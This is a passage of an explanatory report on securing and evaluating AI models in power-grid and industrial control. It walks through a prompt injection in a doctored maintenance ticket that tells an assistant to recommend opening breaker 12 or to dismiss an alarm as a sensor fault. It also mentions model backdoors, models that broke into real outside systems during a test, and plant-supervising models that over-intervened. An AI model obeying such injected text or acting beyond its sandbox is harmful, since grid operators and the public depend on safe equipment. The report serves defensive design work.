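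Computing demands are a weaker objection, at least for this company. MOMENT took about 13 milliseconds per input on Wen and Chen's graphics card, compared with 0.3 for the small network. Scoring 400 transformers one after another would therefore take about five seconds of every minute. The objection is stronger for a small controller in a substation, because MOMENT's file is about 10,000 times larger than the small network's. It matters more whether the company needs the model at all. CISA and its partners tell operators to first consider whether an established capability would meet the need. For transformers with years of records, the company should require the pretrained model to beat ten simple statistics on the company's own data. The case for pretraining is stronger for a newly installed transformer with no history.

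### Language models on alarms and diagnosis

Small language models are much better at putting the explanation of an alarm into words than at finding the cause. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, tested four models that run on a single graphics card. In each of 260 simulated incidents, a tank level or vessel temperature departed from normal because the process had changed, an instrument was failing or the data had been corrupted on the way. Conventional detectors named the right cause in 90% of incidents. The language models did so in 47% to 59% when given the same evidence, and in 5% to 41% when given only the raw readings. With only the readings, two of them named the instrument as the cause almost every time, so they would have scored nearly perfectly on a test made up entirely of instrument faults.

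Klymenko then gave the models the detectors' verdict and asked only for an explanation. Software checked that each answer gave the detectors' cause, contained no invented numbers and suggested a suitable next step. It accepted 1,296 of 1,300 answers. Klymenko rated 50 of the accepted explanations and found 46 faithful to the evidence. This is a good result for a local model, but the detectors had been wrong in 26 of the incidents, and the accepted explanations for those incidents stated the wrong cause just as fluently. Letting the language model overrule the detectors would have increased the number of errors. The model that was best at correcting them would have fixed nine of the 26 wrong verdicts but contradicted 89 of the 234 correct ones.

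These were small and fairly old models. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) put stronger, more recent reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, in charge of a simulated chemical plant. The models could adjust settings within limits, switch on prepared control loops and start approved procedures, but could not move valves directly. They stabilised the plant after almost every disturbance that had shut it down under basic control, and identified causes that a rule-based supervisor missed.

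The models also intervened in disturbances that would have corrected themselves, abandoned diagnoses and sometimes destabilised a vessel over several steps. A test that counted only avoided shutdowns would have missed much of this behaviour. Alhazmi's set-up also made the task easier than it would be in a real plant, because the simulator that checked proposed actions knew the exact state of the plant and the disturbance affecting it. Real plants don't have such complete information, so these failures would probably be more common in practice.

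Tests on grid tasks are smaller. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that studies whether a new plant or customer can connect to the grid. The agent chose the right analysis tools 84% of the time in 50 scenarios on a standard test grid. If each scenario counts once, that is 42 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from 71% to 92%. The agent could also run the right tool with the wrong assumptions, so 84% is at best an upper limit on the share of studies that were sound.

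For switching plans, it is hard even to decide what counts as a correct answer. The model in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* learned to imitate plans from an optimisation program that used a simplified, linear model of power flow. Checking whether its plans match the program's would be easy, but would not reveal plans that are unsafe because of something the linear model omits, such as voltage problems.

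### Why a high score can mislead

For years, researchers scored detectors with a rule called point adjustment, which inflates the results. If a detector flags any moment of a fault, the rule counts every moment of that fault as detected. This makes some sense, since control-room staff need only one alarm to start investigating. But it inflates scores because a single lucky hit can count as hundreds of correct readings, while false alarms are still counted one reading at a time.

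Suppose a recording has 10,000 readings, including 12 faults of 100 readings each, and a detector flags 3% of readings at random, without using the data. Without adjustment, its precision is 12%, its recall is 3% and its F1 is about 0.05. With adjustment, flagging any reading in a fault earns credit for all 100. The chance of hitting a given fault at least once is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%, so the detector gets credit for about 1,143 abnormal readings. It also raises 264 false alarms. Its precision rises to 81%, its recall to 95% and its F1 to 0.88.

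Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could outperform published detectors under point adjustment. The rule still affects recent comparisons. When Moya-Mota and colleagues compared six detectors on recordings with several signals, TimesNet ranked last by VUS-PR but third by point-adjusted F1.

VUS-PR is now the main measure on the TSB-AD benchmarks. Researchers plot precision against recall for every possible alarm limit and measure the area under the curve. They repeat this with increasingly wide margins around each labelled fault, so that slightly early or late alarms get partial credit, and combine the areas into a volume. The result therefore doesn't depend on one convenient choice of limit or margin, but a detector can still improve it by raising its anomaly score over a broad stretch around a fault. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly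 Detection* (2026) proposes a correction. On one series, the correction lowered the result for a detector with such broad responses from 0.541 to 0.253, while the result for Chronos, which reacted sharply at the right moments, only fell from 0.987 to 0.917.

Other measures count whole faults or compare ranges of time. The most useful results for the company would be the number of faults found, the warning time and the false alarms per day, all at the alarm limit it will use, and a high VUS-PR doesn't provide any of these.

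The same method can get very different scores on the same data. PCA scores 0.833 on SWaT in Uray and colleagues' comparison but 0.651 in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026). When Moya-Mota and colleagues re-ran published detectors under one protocol, KAN-AD fell from 0.41 to 0.32 and USAD rose from 0.30 to 0.40. A vendor's claimed lead of a few hundredths therefore means very little unless someone ran all the detectors the same way. Moya-Mota and colleagues also note that earlier benchmarks contained wrong labels and faults so obvious that almost any method would find them.

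Plants also change after the training data ends. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) applied a common score to the errors of five conventional detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI, without point adjustment. They set the alarm limit so that 1% of the normal training readings would exceed it. On later normal data from SWaT, four of the five detectors exceeded the limit 78% to 80% of the time. Three of these four had respectable AUCs (0.81 to 0.85) because they still ranked many attacks above normal readings, but with that limit all four would have raised too many false alarms to be usable in a control room. Refitting to recent data is also risky, because the detector can come to treat a long attack as normal.

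A pretrained model may have been trained on the test data, in which case the test doesn't measure how it handles new data. Researchers who train a conventional detector keep the test data separate, but the provider of a pretrained model gathers series from many public sources, which may include the benchmark and its faults. Without a full list of the training data, nobody outside the provider can tell. Such leakage would normally make forecasts look too good. In fault detection, it could also make the model look worse than it is, because a model that has memorized an attack may predict it and therefore give it a low anomaly score.

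Language models raise the same concern. Attia El Hili and colleagues had them write new detection statistics from plots of example data, but withheld the dataset and domain names so that the models could not rely on remembered benchmarks. With these statistics added, their simple detector reached 0.588, matching the best pretrained model. The company can avoid the problem more easily by testing on its own private records, preferably ones from after the model's release.

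### Rare faults and the flood of false alarms

Benchmarks also contain far more trouble than a real plant does. According to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), abnormal readings make up 12.1% of the test data in SWaT, 5.8% in WADI and 4.0% in HAI. Suppose that only 1 in 100,000 of the transmission company's readings is abnormal, and that its model detects 95% of abnormal readings and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal ones. The probability that an alarm is real follows from Bayes' rule:

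P(real | alarm) = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of abnormal readings, *s* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Of the company's 576,000 daily scores, about 5.8 are for abnormal readings, and the model flags 5.5 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the normal readings, producing 576 false alarms. So fewer than 1 in 100 of the roughly 581 daily alarms are real.

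The same detector would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97 on a recording with SWaT's share of abnormal readings, but an F1 of about 0.02 at the company.

ISA-18.2, a widely used industry standard for alarm management, treats about 150 alarms a day at one staffed position as likely to be acceptable and about 300 as the most that is manageable. The model alone would produce one alarm every two and a half minutes, almost twice that maximum, before counting any SCADA alarms. CISA and its partners set no numerical limit, but in their example of a generator-monitoring system, false alarms must be "rare", and they ask operators to compare false positives with the base rate of real ones.

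The calculation overstates the problem in one respect, because it treats every reading as a separate alarm. Alarm software can group consecutive readings or wait until the score has been high for several minutes. Requiring three high scores in a row would leave almost no false alarms if errors were independent, but errors tend to cluster. A broken sensor or an unusually hot afternoon can distort hundreds of readings, so the company has to measure how much grouping helps. There is time to wait ten minutes for confirmation of a slow thermal fault, but not of a short circuit.

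Real faults cluster as well, which makes the problem worse for staff. A fault lasting six hours produces 360 abnormal readings, so an average of 5.8 a day could mean one such fault every two months. The model would almost certainly flag the fault at some point, but staff would have dismissed false alarms every day for weeks and might well dismiss the real one too. For half of the flagged readings to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000, one hundredth of the 0.1% assumed here.

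### Testing in stages

A benchmark can help the company choose which models to try, but it can't show how a model will behave with the company's own sensors and software. CISA and its partners recommend moving to live operation in stages.

Testing starts on purpose-built infrastructure, and the first tests can be crude because those are quick to repeat. The company might replay a year of historian data with artificial faults added, which would expose many false alarms and mismatched data formats within days. The next stage uses more realistic systems that are still separate from production, including hardware in the loop (real equipment connected to a simulated process). For example, a real substation controller could send readings from a simulated transformer through a copy of SCADA. Engineers could then see what the model does when readings arrive late, twice or not at all. Virtualised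 controllers can speed this up where physical effects don't matter.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes how its models broke into real outside systems during security tests because a supposedly simulated environment was connected to the internet by mistake. A rig for testing grid agents therefore must have no network route to live equipment and no passwords that work on it, since telling an agent it is in a simulation does not make its actions harmless.

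Under the guidance, the model should go into production only after sufficient testing elsewhere, and should then be tested further there. The operator decides what counts as sufficient. A cautious operator would have the model score 20 transformers for several months while staff continue to rely on the existing alarms and engineers review what the model would have flagged. With 28,800 scores a day, this would give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate but reveal very little about missed faults. If one transformer in 200 develops a serious fault each year (an invented rate), a group of 20 will on average produce one fault every ten years. Evidence about missed faults therefore has to come mainly from old fault records, simulations and artificial faults, and its value depends on how closely these resemble future faults.

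## What does security by design require before the model is connected?

The transmission company's trial on 20 transformers will reveal little about missed faults, and no list of test attacks is complete. The company must therefore also limit the damage that a wrong output can do, whether the cause is an attack or an honest mistake. Security by design means building these limits into a system from the start. Thapa and colleagues describe the goal as "bounded deployment", in which an AI system has restricted authority and few connections, and its errors can affect only a small part of the plant.

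### Whether to install a model at all

In the joint guidance, CISA and its partners work through the decision for a fictional organisation that wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator. The system has to detect potential failures 30 days in advance. The organisation will consider it a success if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness, a combined measure of a machine's productive output, rises by 10%. The organisation also requires that data collection stay within an 80% limit on network bandwidth, that the system log every access to the data, and that false alarms be rare and give staff enough context to act.

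An organisation that writes down such targets before it talks to vendors can later judge a product against them. But a real assessment should fill several gaps in the example. The only risk listed is that the organisation might replace equipment too early, although a missed failure would usually cost more. There is also no target for the share of failures that the system must detect. A single generator may fail only once in several years, so a 25% drop in one year's downtime could easily be due to chance.

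The transmission company should decide separately whether to adopt the time-series model and the assistant. The time-series model has to beat simple statistics on the company's own records. The alternative to the assistant is an ordinary search engine for manuals and tickets, which returns the original page and can't make up equipment. With the assistant, the company would be paying for the ability to connect today's gas reading with last year's repair, which a search engine can't do. Drafting switching suggestions adds its own risks, and the company could buy the assistant without that function. Suppose, though, that the company adopts the model, the assistant and the switching suggestions.

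### Letting data out without letting commands in

Engineers divide an industrial network into zones, groups of equipment with similar security needs, and allow traffic between zones only through controlled links called conduits. Both terms come from the IEC 62443 standards. The time-series model gets its own zone inside the plant network, and the assistant stays on the business network.

CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant network pushes data out. The historian sends a copy of the readings every minute, so the assistant never has to log in and fetch them. Alternatively, a broker, a server between the two networks, receives the data and passes on only the fields the assistant needs. Either way, an intruder who takes over the assistant has no standing connection into the plant.

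A firewall can enforce this one-way flow with software rules, but someone can misconfigure them. A data diode enforces it in hardware, typically with a transmitter on the plant side of an optical link and only a receiver on the other. Even an attacker with full control of the assistant cannot send a command back through it.

One-way transfer does not stop bad data from travelling in the permitted direction, so a falsified oil temperature reaches the assistant as easily as a true one. It also does not protect network diagrams once they are on the business network, where an intruder may find them more easily than in the plant.

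The assistant's answers can't appear on the SCADA screens, so staff have to read them on a separate computer and enter any switching by hand. This is slow, but it prevents a software error from turning a draft into a command. The joint guidance recommends putting AI monitoring displays on the existing control-room screens where possible. The company can do that for the time-series model, which already runs inside the plant network, but doing it for the assistant would mean opening a path back into that network.

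### Permissions for a program that can be talked into things

Zones alone are a weak defence if everything inside a zone trusts everything else. Under zero trust, no person, device or program gets access merely because of its place in the network, and designers assume that an intruder is already inside. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State, applies this principle to industrial plants. The agencies warn against copying office security practices unchanged, because a security control that interrupts a physical process can cause harm.

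The central measure is least privilege, which gives each account only the rights its task requires. Some controllers let an operator set read and write permissions for each data point. The time-series model could then read temperature, load and gas values but write only its anomaly scores. If its weights contained a backdoor, the model could still produce false scores, but it couldn't start a fan or change an alarm limit.

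The assistant needs a similarly short list of tools. It can search documents, read the copied data and submit a draft switching plan for checking. It can't send email, browse the web or edit tickets. An injected instruction to send a network diagram to an outsider then fails because the assistant has no way to send it, provided that the screen showing its answers doesn't load links or images from them. The assistant can still use a permitted tool badly, for example by searching for the wrong transformer's manual.

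Both models also need their own accounts. CISA and its partners ask operators to log an AI system under a different identity from people and ordinary machines. Otherwise, an investigator who finds 300 document searches under an engineer's name can't tell which ones the engineer made. A separate account also prevents the assistant from inheriting the access rights of whoever is asking, which matters most when that person is a senior engineer with access to relay settings.

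Plant network accounts should have no connection to office accounts. CISA's zero-trust guide describes how intruders steal credentials from an office directory and use shared accounts to move into the plant network, and it recommends entirely separate directories. Anyone who needs remote access, such as the vendor's support staff, should go through a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only entrance and requires a second proof of identity.

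The model's authority should not depend on arguments it generates. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating industrial language models, defines three levels of authority. An advisory model can explain and recommend checks, a supervised model can propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve, and a constrained autonomous model can propose actions within a fixed operating range. Site rules can narrow this authority during an emergency, but the model can't widen it by generating reasons why the situation requires more. The company's assistant drafts switching plans, so it is already at the supervised level by these definitions.

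### A simple controller behind a complex one

Permissions determine which actions a model can take, but a permitted action can still be dangerous in some conditions. Engineers have a well-tested design, the Simplex architecture, for controllers that are too complex to verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can guarantee is safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller to use.

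*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. In the example, engineers have proved that a slow program sorts lists correctly but can't prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program reorder the items but not add, delete or change any, and then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, however faulty the fast program is.

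In a physical plant, a monitor often can't determine whether a command is correct, but it can check whether the simple controller could recover from the state the command leads to. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

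Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied the pattern to a small local grid. A neural network controlled the voltage from a solar inverter, backed by a droop controller, a conventional device that adjusts voltage and frequency as power flows change. The researchers constructed a function *h* that is positive only in states from which the droop controller can keep the voltage safe indefinitely. Before each command from the neural network takes effect, the monitor predicts *h* one time step ahead and hands control to the droop controller if

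*ĥ*(*x*, *u*) − *λ*(*u*) ≤ 0

where *x* is the present state of the grid, *u* is the proposed command, *ĥ* is the predicted value and *λ* is the largest possible error in that prediction. If the prediction is 0.10 and the error could be as large as 0.15, for example, the true value might be negative, so the droop controller takes over. It also takes over if the grid is so close to its operating limits that it could cross them within one step. Control returns to the neural network only when *h* is likely to stay positive for several steps, which prevents constant switching back and forth. In a detailed power-system simulator, the design kept the voltage safe even when the researchers attacked the neural network.

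This guarantee depends on the simple controller being separate from the complex software. Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the controller, that the controller always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers have assumed. A second copy of the model would fail this test. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, cites operating experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern is software faults shared by every identical copy and the established defence is to use a different design.

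The pattern also limits the complex controller to as much freedom as engineers can certify for the simple one, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. If engineers can prove safety only for a narrow range of states, the monitor will intervene long before there is any danger. The proof can be difficult, but Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace it.

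Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose Simplex for systems that contain foundation models. They argue that it separates capability from authority, so a model can contribute without anyone having to prove it correct. They distinguish switching, in which the simple controller takes over completely, from shielding, in which the monitor only blocks or alters individual actions. The paper is a research agenda and reports no measurements of its own. A monitor can also act only on conditions it can observe.

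The company's time-series model has no control to take away, but the company can still apply the principle by leaving its fixed temperature limits active in SCADA. An alarm then sounds if the model's score exceeds 4 or the oil temperature exceeds, say, 100°C. The model can add alarms but can't cancel any. This would eventually catch the slow cooling failure, which the model misses because it predicts the readings so accurately that its score stays low.

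It would not reduce false alarms, and it would miss an overheating transformer if an intruder had falsified the temperature, because both checks use the same reading. Many large oil-filled transformers also have a Buchholz relay, a mechanical safeguard that reacts to gas or a surge of oil inside the tank and needs no network data. If the company ever lets a model run the cooling fans to save electricity, the substation controller should keep its own rule that starts every fan at a set temperature.

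### Checking a switching plan

No simple controller could draft switching plans in the assistant's place, but conventional software can check the assistant's drafts. The first step is to restrict what the assistant can propose. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, the model can only list lines to open, up to a fixed number, in a format that other software can read and verify. This excludes vague or invented commands, but a valid command to open one line can still overload another.

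*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) adds a check of the physical consequences. The language model has no credentials for any equipment. It submits a command in a fixed format, and conventional software uses a copy of the grid model to calculate the power flows that would result. If the command would split the network, overload a line or disconnect too many customers, the software blocks it, lists the limits it would break and refers it to a person.

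Rafy tested this on a standard 14-node grid, with a random generator in place of a manipulated language model. In 500 trials, the generator proposed 421 unsafe actions. Checking only the format let all of them through, a filter for suspicious phrases let 210 through, and the power-flow check let none through. Half of all checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

The perfect score is limited evidence, as Rafy acknowledges, because the check used the same grid model that determined which actions counted as unsafe. The tests with an inaccurate model are more informative. When customers' loads differed from the recorded values by up to 20%, the check approved 5.6% of unsafe actions. When lines could carry 20% less than their recorded ratings, it approved 30%. The company's power-flow check therefore depends on accurate equipment records, which someone has to keep up to date.

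Xia's solar simulation shows the same weakness under attack. Conventional checking software approved 95% of unsafe requests because it relied on falsified telemetry. Xia then built a check that starts from the uncompromised customer meters. It adds the voltage rise expected from the request to the metered voltage and compares the sum with the legal limit. This cut the approval rate for unsafe requests to 3.1%.

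When the original software was given the same meter readings, and both methods were tuned to reject equally many safe requests, it approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the separate check. Independent evidence evidently helps more when it is used to test the final claim directly than when software combines it with data that may be false. In the main test, the separate check also rejected 22% of safe requests, all of them within 1% of the limit. Attackers who adapted to the check still got 20% of unsafe requests approved.

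Such checks are not yet standard. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) compares existing grid assistants and rates verification as "partial" in Grid-Agent and "implicit" in X-GridAgent. An operator should ask a vendor which calculation can block a suggestion and what data that calculation uses.

### Following an injected instruction through the design

In the company's design, the time-series model inside the plant network can write only scores. A data diode carries copies of the readings and alarms out to the assistant on the business network, where the checking software tests any switching plan before staff see it. Staff read the result on a separate screen and enter any switching through SCADA themselves.

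Suppose the attacker again alters a maintenance ticket using the contractor's stolen account. The attacker could add an instruction for the assistant to recommend opening breaker 12 to clear a diagnostic code. Or the attacker could reuse the earlier false note, which attributes the transformer's next alarm to a known sensor fault so that staff leave the transformer in service.

| Stage | "Open breaker 12" | "Known sensor fault" |
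|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | Accepts it, since contractors write tickets | Accepts it |
| Text filter | May catch it | Probably passes it as an ordinary note |
| Assistant | May draft the plan | May explain the alarm away |
| Format check | Passes, because breaker 12 exists | Has no plan to examine |
| Power-flow check | Blocks it, because a nearby line would overload | Has no plan to examine |
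| Fixed temperature limit | Not needed | Raises a second alarm at 100°C |

The design stops the first instruction before staff see the plan. Even if the power-flow check had failed, the assistant could not have operated the breaker, and a person would have had to make the mistake. The second instruction reaches the control room intact because it advises doing nothing, so the checking software has nothing to calculate. The fixed limit catches the fault later, when the transformer is hotter and staff have less time.

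The company can close much of this gap with a conventional rule that keeps every alarm open until a second sensor or an inspection confirms that the original sensor is faulty. The assistant can suggest a sensor fault but can't close the alarm. Misra and colleagues similarly judge a proposed action separately from the diagnosis behind it, and treat holding, verifying and escalating as proper actions when the evidence is poor. But holding isn't always safe on a power grid, where a faulty transformer keeps heating while people investigate, so the rule also needs a time limit.

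### Controlling what the vendor delivers

All these limits rely on the company knowing which software it is running. Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run the system, from training data and model weights to document collections, cloud services and update channels. Besides its vendor and the two model providers, the company probably depends on dozens of software projects.

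The simplest measure is to keep the model version fixed. The contract forbids the vendor from changing either model without notice, and the company repeats its tests before it accepts a new version. This would have prevented the unannounced update that hid moderate faults. A fixed version also keeps its known weaknesses, so the company needs a deadline for testing and installing security patches.

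Digital signatures let the company enforce the fixed version. The provider calculates a fingerprint of the model file, which changes if even one number in the file changes, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The company's server recalculates the fingerprint, verifies the signature with the provider's public key and refuses to load a file that doesn't match. The vendor can sign manuals in the same way, so that the company can detect whether an intruder has changed a temperature limit. If the model runs in the provider's cloud, the company never receives the file, so it has to trust the provider's version label.

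A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a product. When researchers find a flaw in a software library, a company that uses the product can check whether it is affected. An AI bill of materials also lists items such as the underlying model, its training data and later adaptations. It could also show that two competing products contain the same model. CISA and its partners tell operators to request an SBOM and to find out where the vendor's models run. CISA notes in the zero-trust guide that such lists rarely exist for older control equipment.

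These measures establish provenance, meaning where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it since. They don't establish that the model behaves safely. A signature is valid even if someone poisoned the training data before the provider signed the weights, or if an untampered model misses slow faults. A genuine manual can also contain a printing error. Provenance does make test results usable, because the company can confirm that the model it tested is the one it installed.

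The remaining measures belong in the contract. CISA and its partners want vendors to tell customers when they find signs that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Ordinary vulnerability notices may not cover this. For example, an assistant that tends to confuse neighbouring breakers may have no security flaw, but every customer needs to know about the problem.

The contract should also settle whether the vendor can train models on the company's data, where the data is stored and who can see it. A trained model can retain a reading for years, even if the reading would otherwise lose its value within hours. The operator should control when AI features are on or off, and the company should test this before signing because turning off the assistant might also disable the alarm list. However, a small utility may have little bargaining power, and a vendor can't pass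 on information that its own model provider withholds.

### What isolation costs

Isolation delays updates, including those that fix security flaws. CISA accepts that plants patch slowly, often only in planned maintenance windows, and recommends more frequent patching for remote-access systems and devices at the edge of the network. For updates to security software, the agency suggests a staging server between the office and the plant, which downloads each update and passes it inwards. The company could deliver new model versions the same way, checking signatures and running tests on the staging server. This takes longer than an automatic update, but for a model with no internet connection and no control over equipment, a few weeks' delay is usually a smaller risk than an untested change.

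Isolation also rules out models that run only in the provider's cloud. The small open-weight models that a company might run instead were the most vulnerable to prompt injection in Watson and colleagues' tests. Bringing the model in-house may therefore protect a company better against network intruders but leave it more exposed to doctored tickets. To avoid this, the company can run a larger model on better hardware, or keep the assistant in the cloud and send it only data that the rules allow to leave. A company that chooses a small model should restrict its tools more tightly and be more reluctant to let it draft switching plans.

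Old equipment is harder to secure. CISA states that most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, and warns that an ordinary network scan can knock an old device offline. Many controllers can't support individual accounts, let alone permissions for each data point. CISA recommends putting compensating controls around such devices. A gateway can send their traffic through a secure tunnel, monitoring equipment can observe traffic passively, and a jump host can require a login where the controller can't. Where newer devices support it, the guide favours signing messages over encrypting them, partly because an expired certificate then won't halt operations.

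These replies work well for the assistant, which never needs to contact a substation controller. They work less well for the time-series model, because a gateway can prove only that a reading was not altered after it left the substation. If an intruder has already changed the reading inside a 25-year-old controller, the gateway will protect the false value on its way to the historian. Until the company replaces that controller, it needs a second, separately wired sensor on its most important transformers.

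## What do official guidance and technical standards ask for?

The transmission company can describe how its design limits the harm from a wrong output, but its board, an insurer or an auditor will want records showing that the limits work. Government agencies and standards bodies have published several documents that suggest which records to keep. A guidance document or framework usually lists good practices and leaves the details to the reader, while a standard states requirements that an auditor can check. All of them are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

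### Advice written for plants

CISA and its partners wrote the joint guidance for organisations that own or run critical infrastructure, so it fits the company's situation most closely. It has four principles: understand AI, consider its use in the operational technology (OT) domain, establish governance and assurance frameworks, and embed oversight and failsafe practices. The agencies state in their disclaimer that following the guidance is voluntary. They offer no certificate, so an operator can only say that it followed the guidance and produce its records as evidence.

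The company can keep records to show that it follows most of the advice. To show that its staff understand AI, it could keep proof that they have practised checking the time-series model against a separate sensor, and a written procedure for when the model's output is invalid. The decision to use AI in the plant needs a business case with measurable targets and a contract that covers the company's data. For governance, the company would name who is responsible for each part of the system and keep its test results and proof of security audits by itself or the vendor.

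Oversight requires the most documentation. The agencies want an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them, timestamped logs of inputs and outputs, limits for safe operation, and regular attempts by testers to break the system. They also want the incident plan to explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

However, the agencies rarely specify how good a result has to be. Their example of monitoring a predictive-maintenance system uses statistical process control (a method that flags values outside the usual range of variation) to look for outliers in the predictions, but they give no limit. One operator could follow the guidance with a model that detects 95% of faults and another with a model that detects 40%, provided both had written down their expectations and thresholds.

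The agencies also admit that current international AI standards are "broadly aligned to the deployment of AI systems into IT environments", and they leave operators to work out how far each standard applies to a plant. For example, an office can switch off a compromised chatbot, but the transmission company can switch off its time-series model only because it kept the fixed temperature limits active. Following an IT standard would not necessarily have led it to keep them.

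### NIST's frameworks and drafts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes much of the other American guidance, and a good deal of it is unfinished. NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It has four functions. "Govern" covers responsibilities and policies, "map" covers the setting and its risks, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the results.

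NIST divides these functions into specific outcomes. One is that the organisation has demonstrated the system's performance in conditions similar to those in which it will run, and has documented the measurements. The company's trial on 20 transformers could provide this record. Another is a working way to disengage a system that behaves outside its intended use, which the company could demonstrate with the log of a shutdown exercise. NIST deliberately leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, so the framework sets no test result that a system must achieve.

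On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now use to mean AI in general, so the new title doesn't restrict the framework to more advanced systems. NIST's diagram for the draft shows the same four functions. Version 1.0 remains the latest final version.

A profile adapts a NIST framework to one sector or technology. In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to help operators choose risk-management practices and turn them into requirements that developers and suppliers can act on. Two of its example systems resemble the company's. One is a plant-monitoring system that withstands adversarial input and has monitoring for conditions in which engineers have not verified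 it. The other is a diagnostic assistant that can trace the reasons for its recommendations.

Sheh and Stanley also list needs that a general framework tends to cover only lightly, including deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. Deterministic behaviour will be difficult for language models. An operator can often turn down their randomness, but a model may then give the same wrong answer every time. NIST has apparently not published a draft of the profile yet, so the company can use the note to prepare questions for its vendor but can't claim to meet the profile.

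NIST has made more progress on security. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft, IR 8596, covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. An organisation normally uses such a profile to record which outcomes it achieves now, which it wants to achieve, and how it will close the gap. For the company, a typical gap might be that it logs the assistant's answers but not the documents the assistant retrieved.

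The draft drew more than 1,400 comments. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), many readers had trouble with the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which marked outcomes where the drafters had found nothing specific to AI. The phrase is reasonable in some places, because encrypting a file of model weights is no different from encrypting any other stored file. But commenters pointed out that prompt attacks, theft of model weights and risks from training data go beyond standard controls. NIST would prefer to say only that the drafters identified no AI-specific considerations for a security programme. This wording is more honest, though a hurried reader could still take it to mean that there are none. NIST held working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026 and does not seem to have issued another draft since.

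NIST's control overlays for securing AI systems could eventually be more useful to an assessor. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls such as access rights and logging, and adapts them to one type of system. Federal agencies use the catalogue, and other organisations may adopt it. For each control, NIST also publishes an assessment procedure that lists what to examine, whom to interview and what to test. In August 2025, NIST proposed five overlays, including one for predictive models and one for generative assistants, the two types the company has. The overlays were still in development when NIST scheduled an update on them for a January 2026 workshop.

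Unlike the AI documents, NIST's guide to OT security, SP 800-82, covers plants thoroughly but apparently has little on AI. The latest final version is the third revision, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (January 2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on several technologies in OT, including AI and machine learning.

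The draft of the fourth revision followed in September. The main changes listed in NIST's announcement, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), include more sectors, asset management, network monitoring and zero trust, but not AI. The draft may still discuss AI, since the announcement covers only the highlights. Comments closed on 30 November, so the final version could still change. A company that follows the guide would have an inventory of its equipment, a description of its network architecture and evidence of monitoring, all of which the AI documents assume it has.

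NIST is also still settling the vocabulary for attacks on AI. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of these attacks, with an emphasis on agents, which it said should inform later standards and guides for assessing security. The taxonomy isn't a test, but a shared vocabulary is useful because two test reports that both claim resistance to prompt injection may have tested quite different attacks.

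### A security standard for AI models

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published TS 104 223, a standard for securing AI systems themselves, in April 2025. It builds on a UK government code of practice and sets out 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI has since turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223, with largely the same content. The change mainly gives it more standing, because national standards bodies vote on a European Standard and then adopt it.

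ETSI assigns duties to developers, who create or adapt a model, and to system operators, who deploy it. The two model providers are developers, as is the vendor if it adapts the models, and the company is the system operator. Developers have to keep an audit trail of the design, test the security of a system before release and publish cryptographic fingerprints of the model components they supply. The company has to test the system again before deployment and log system and user actions. It can use the fingerprints for the signature checks in its design.

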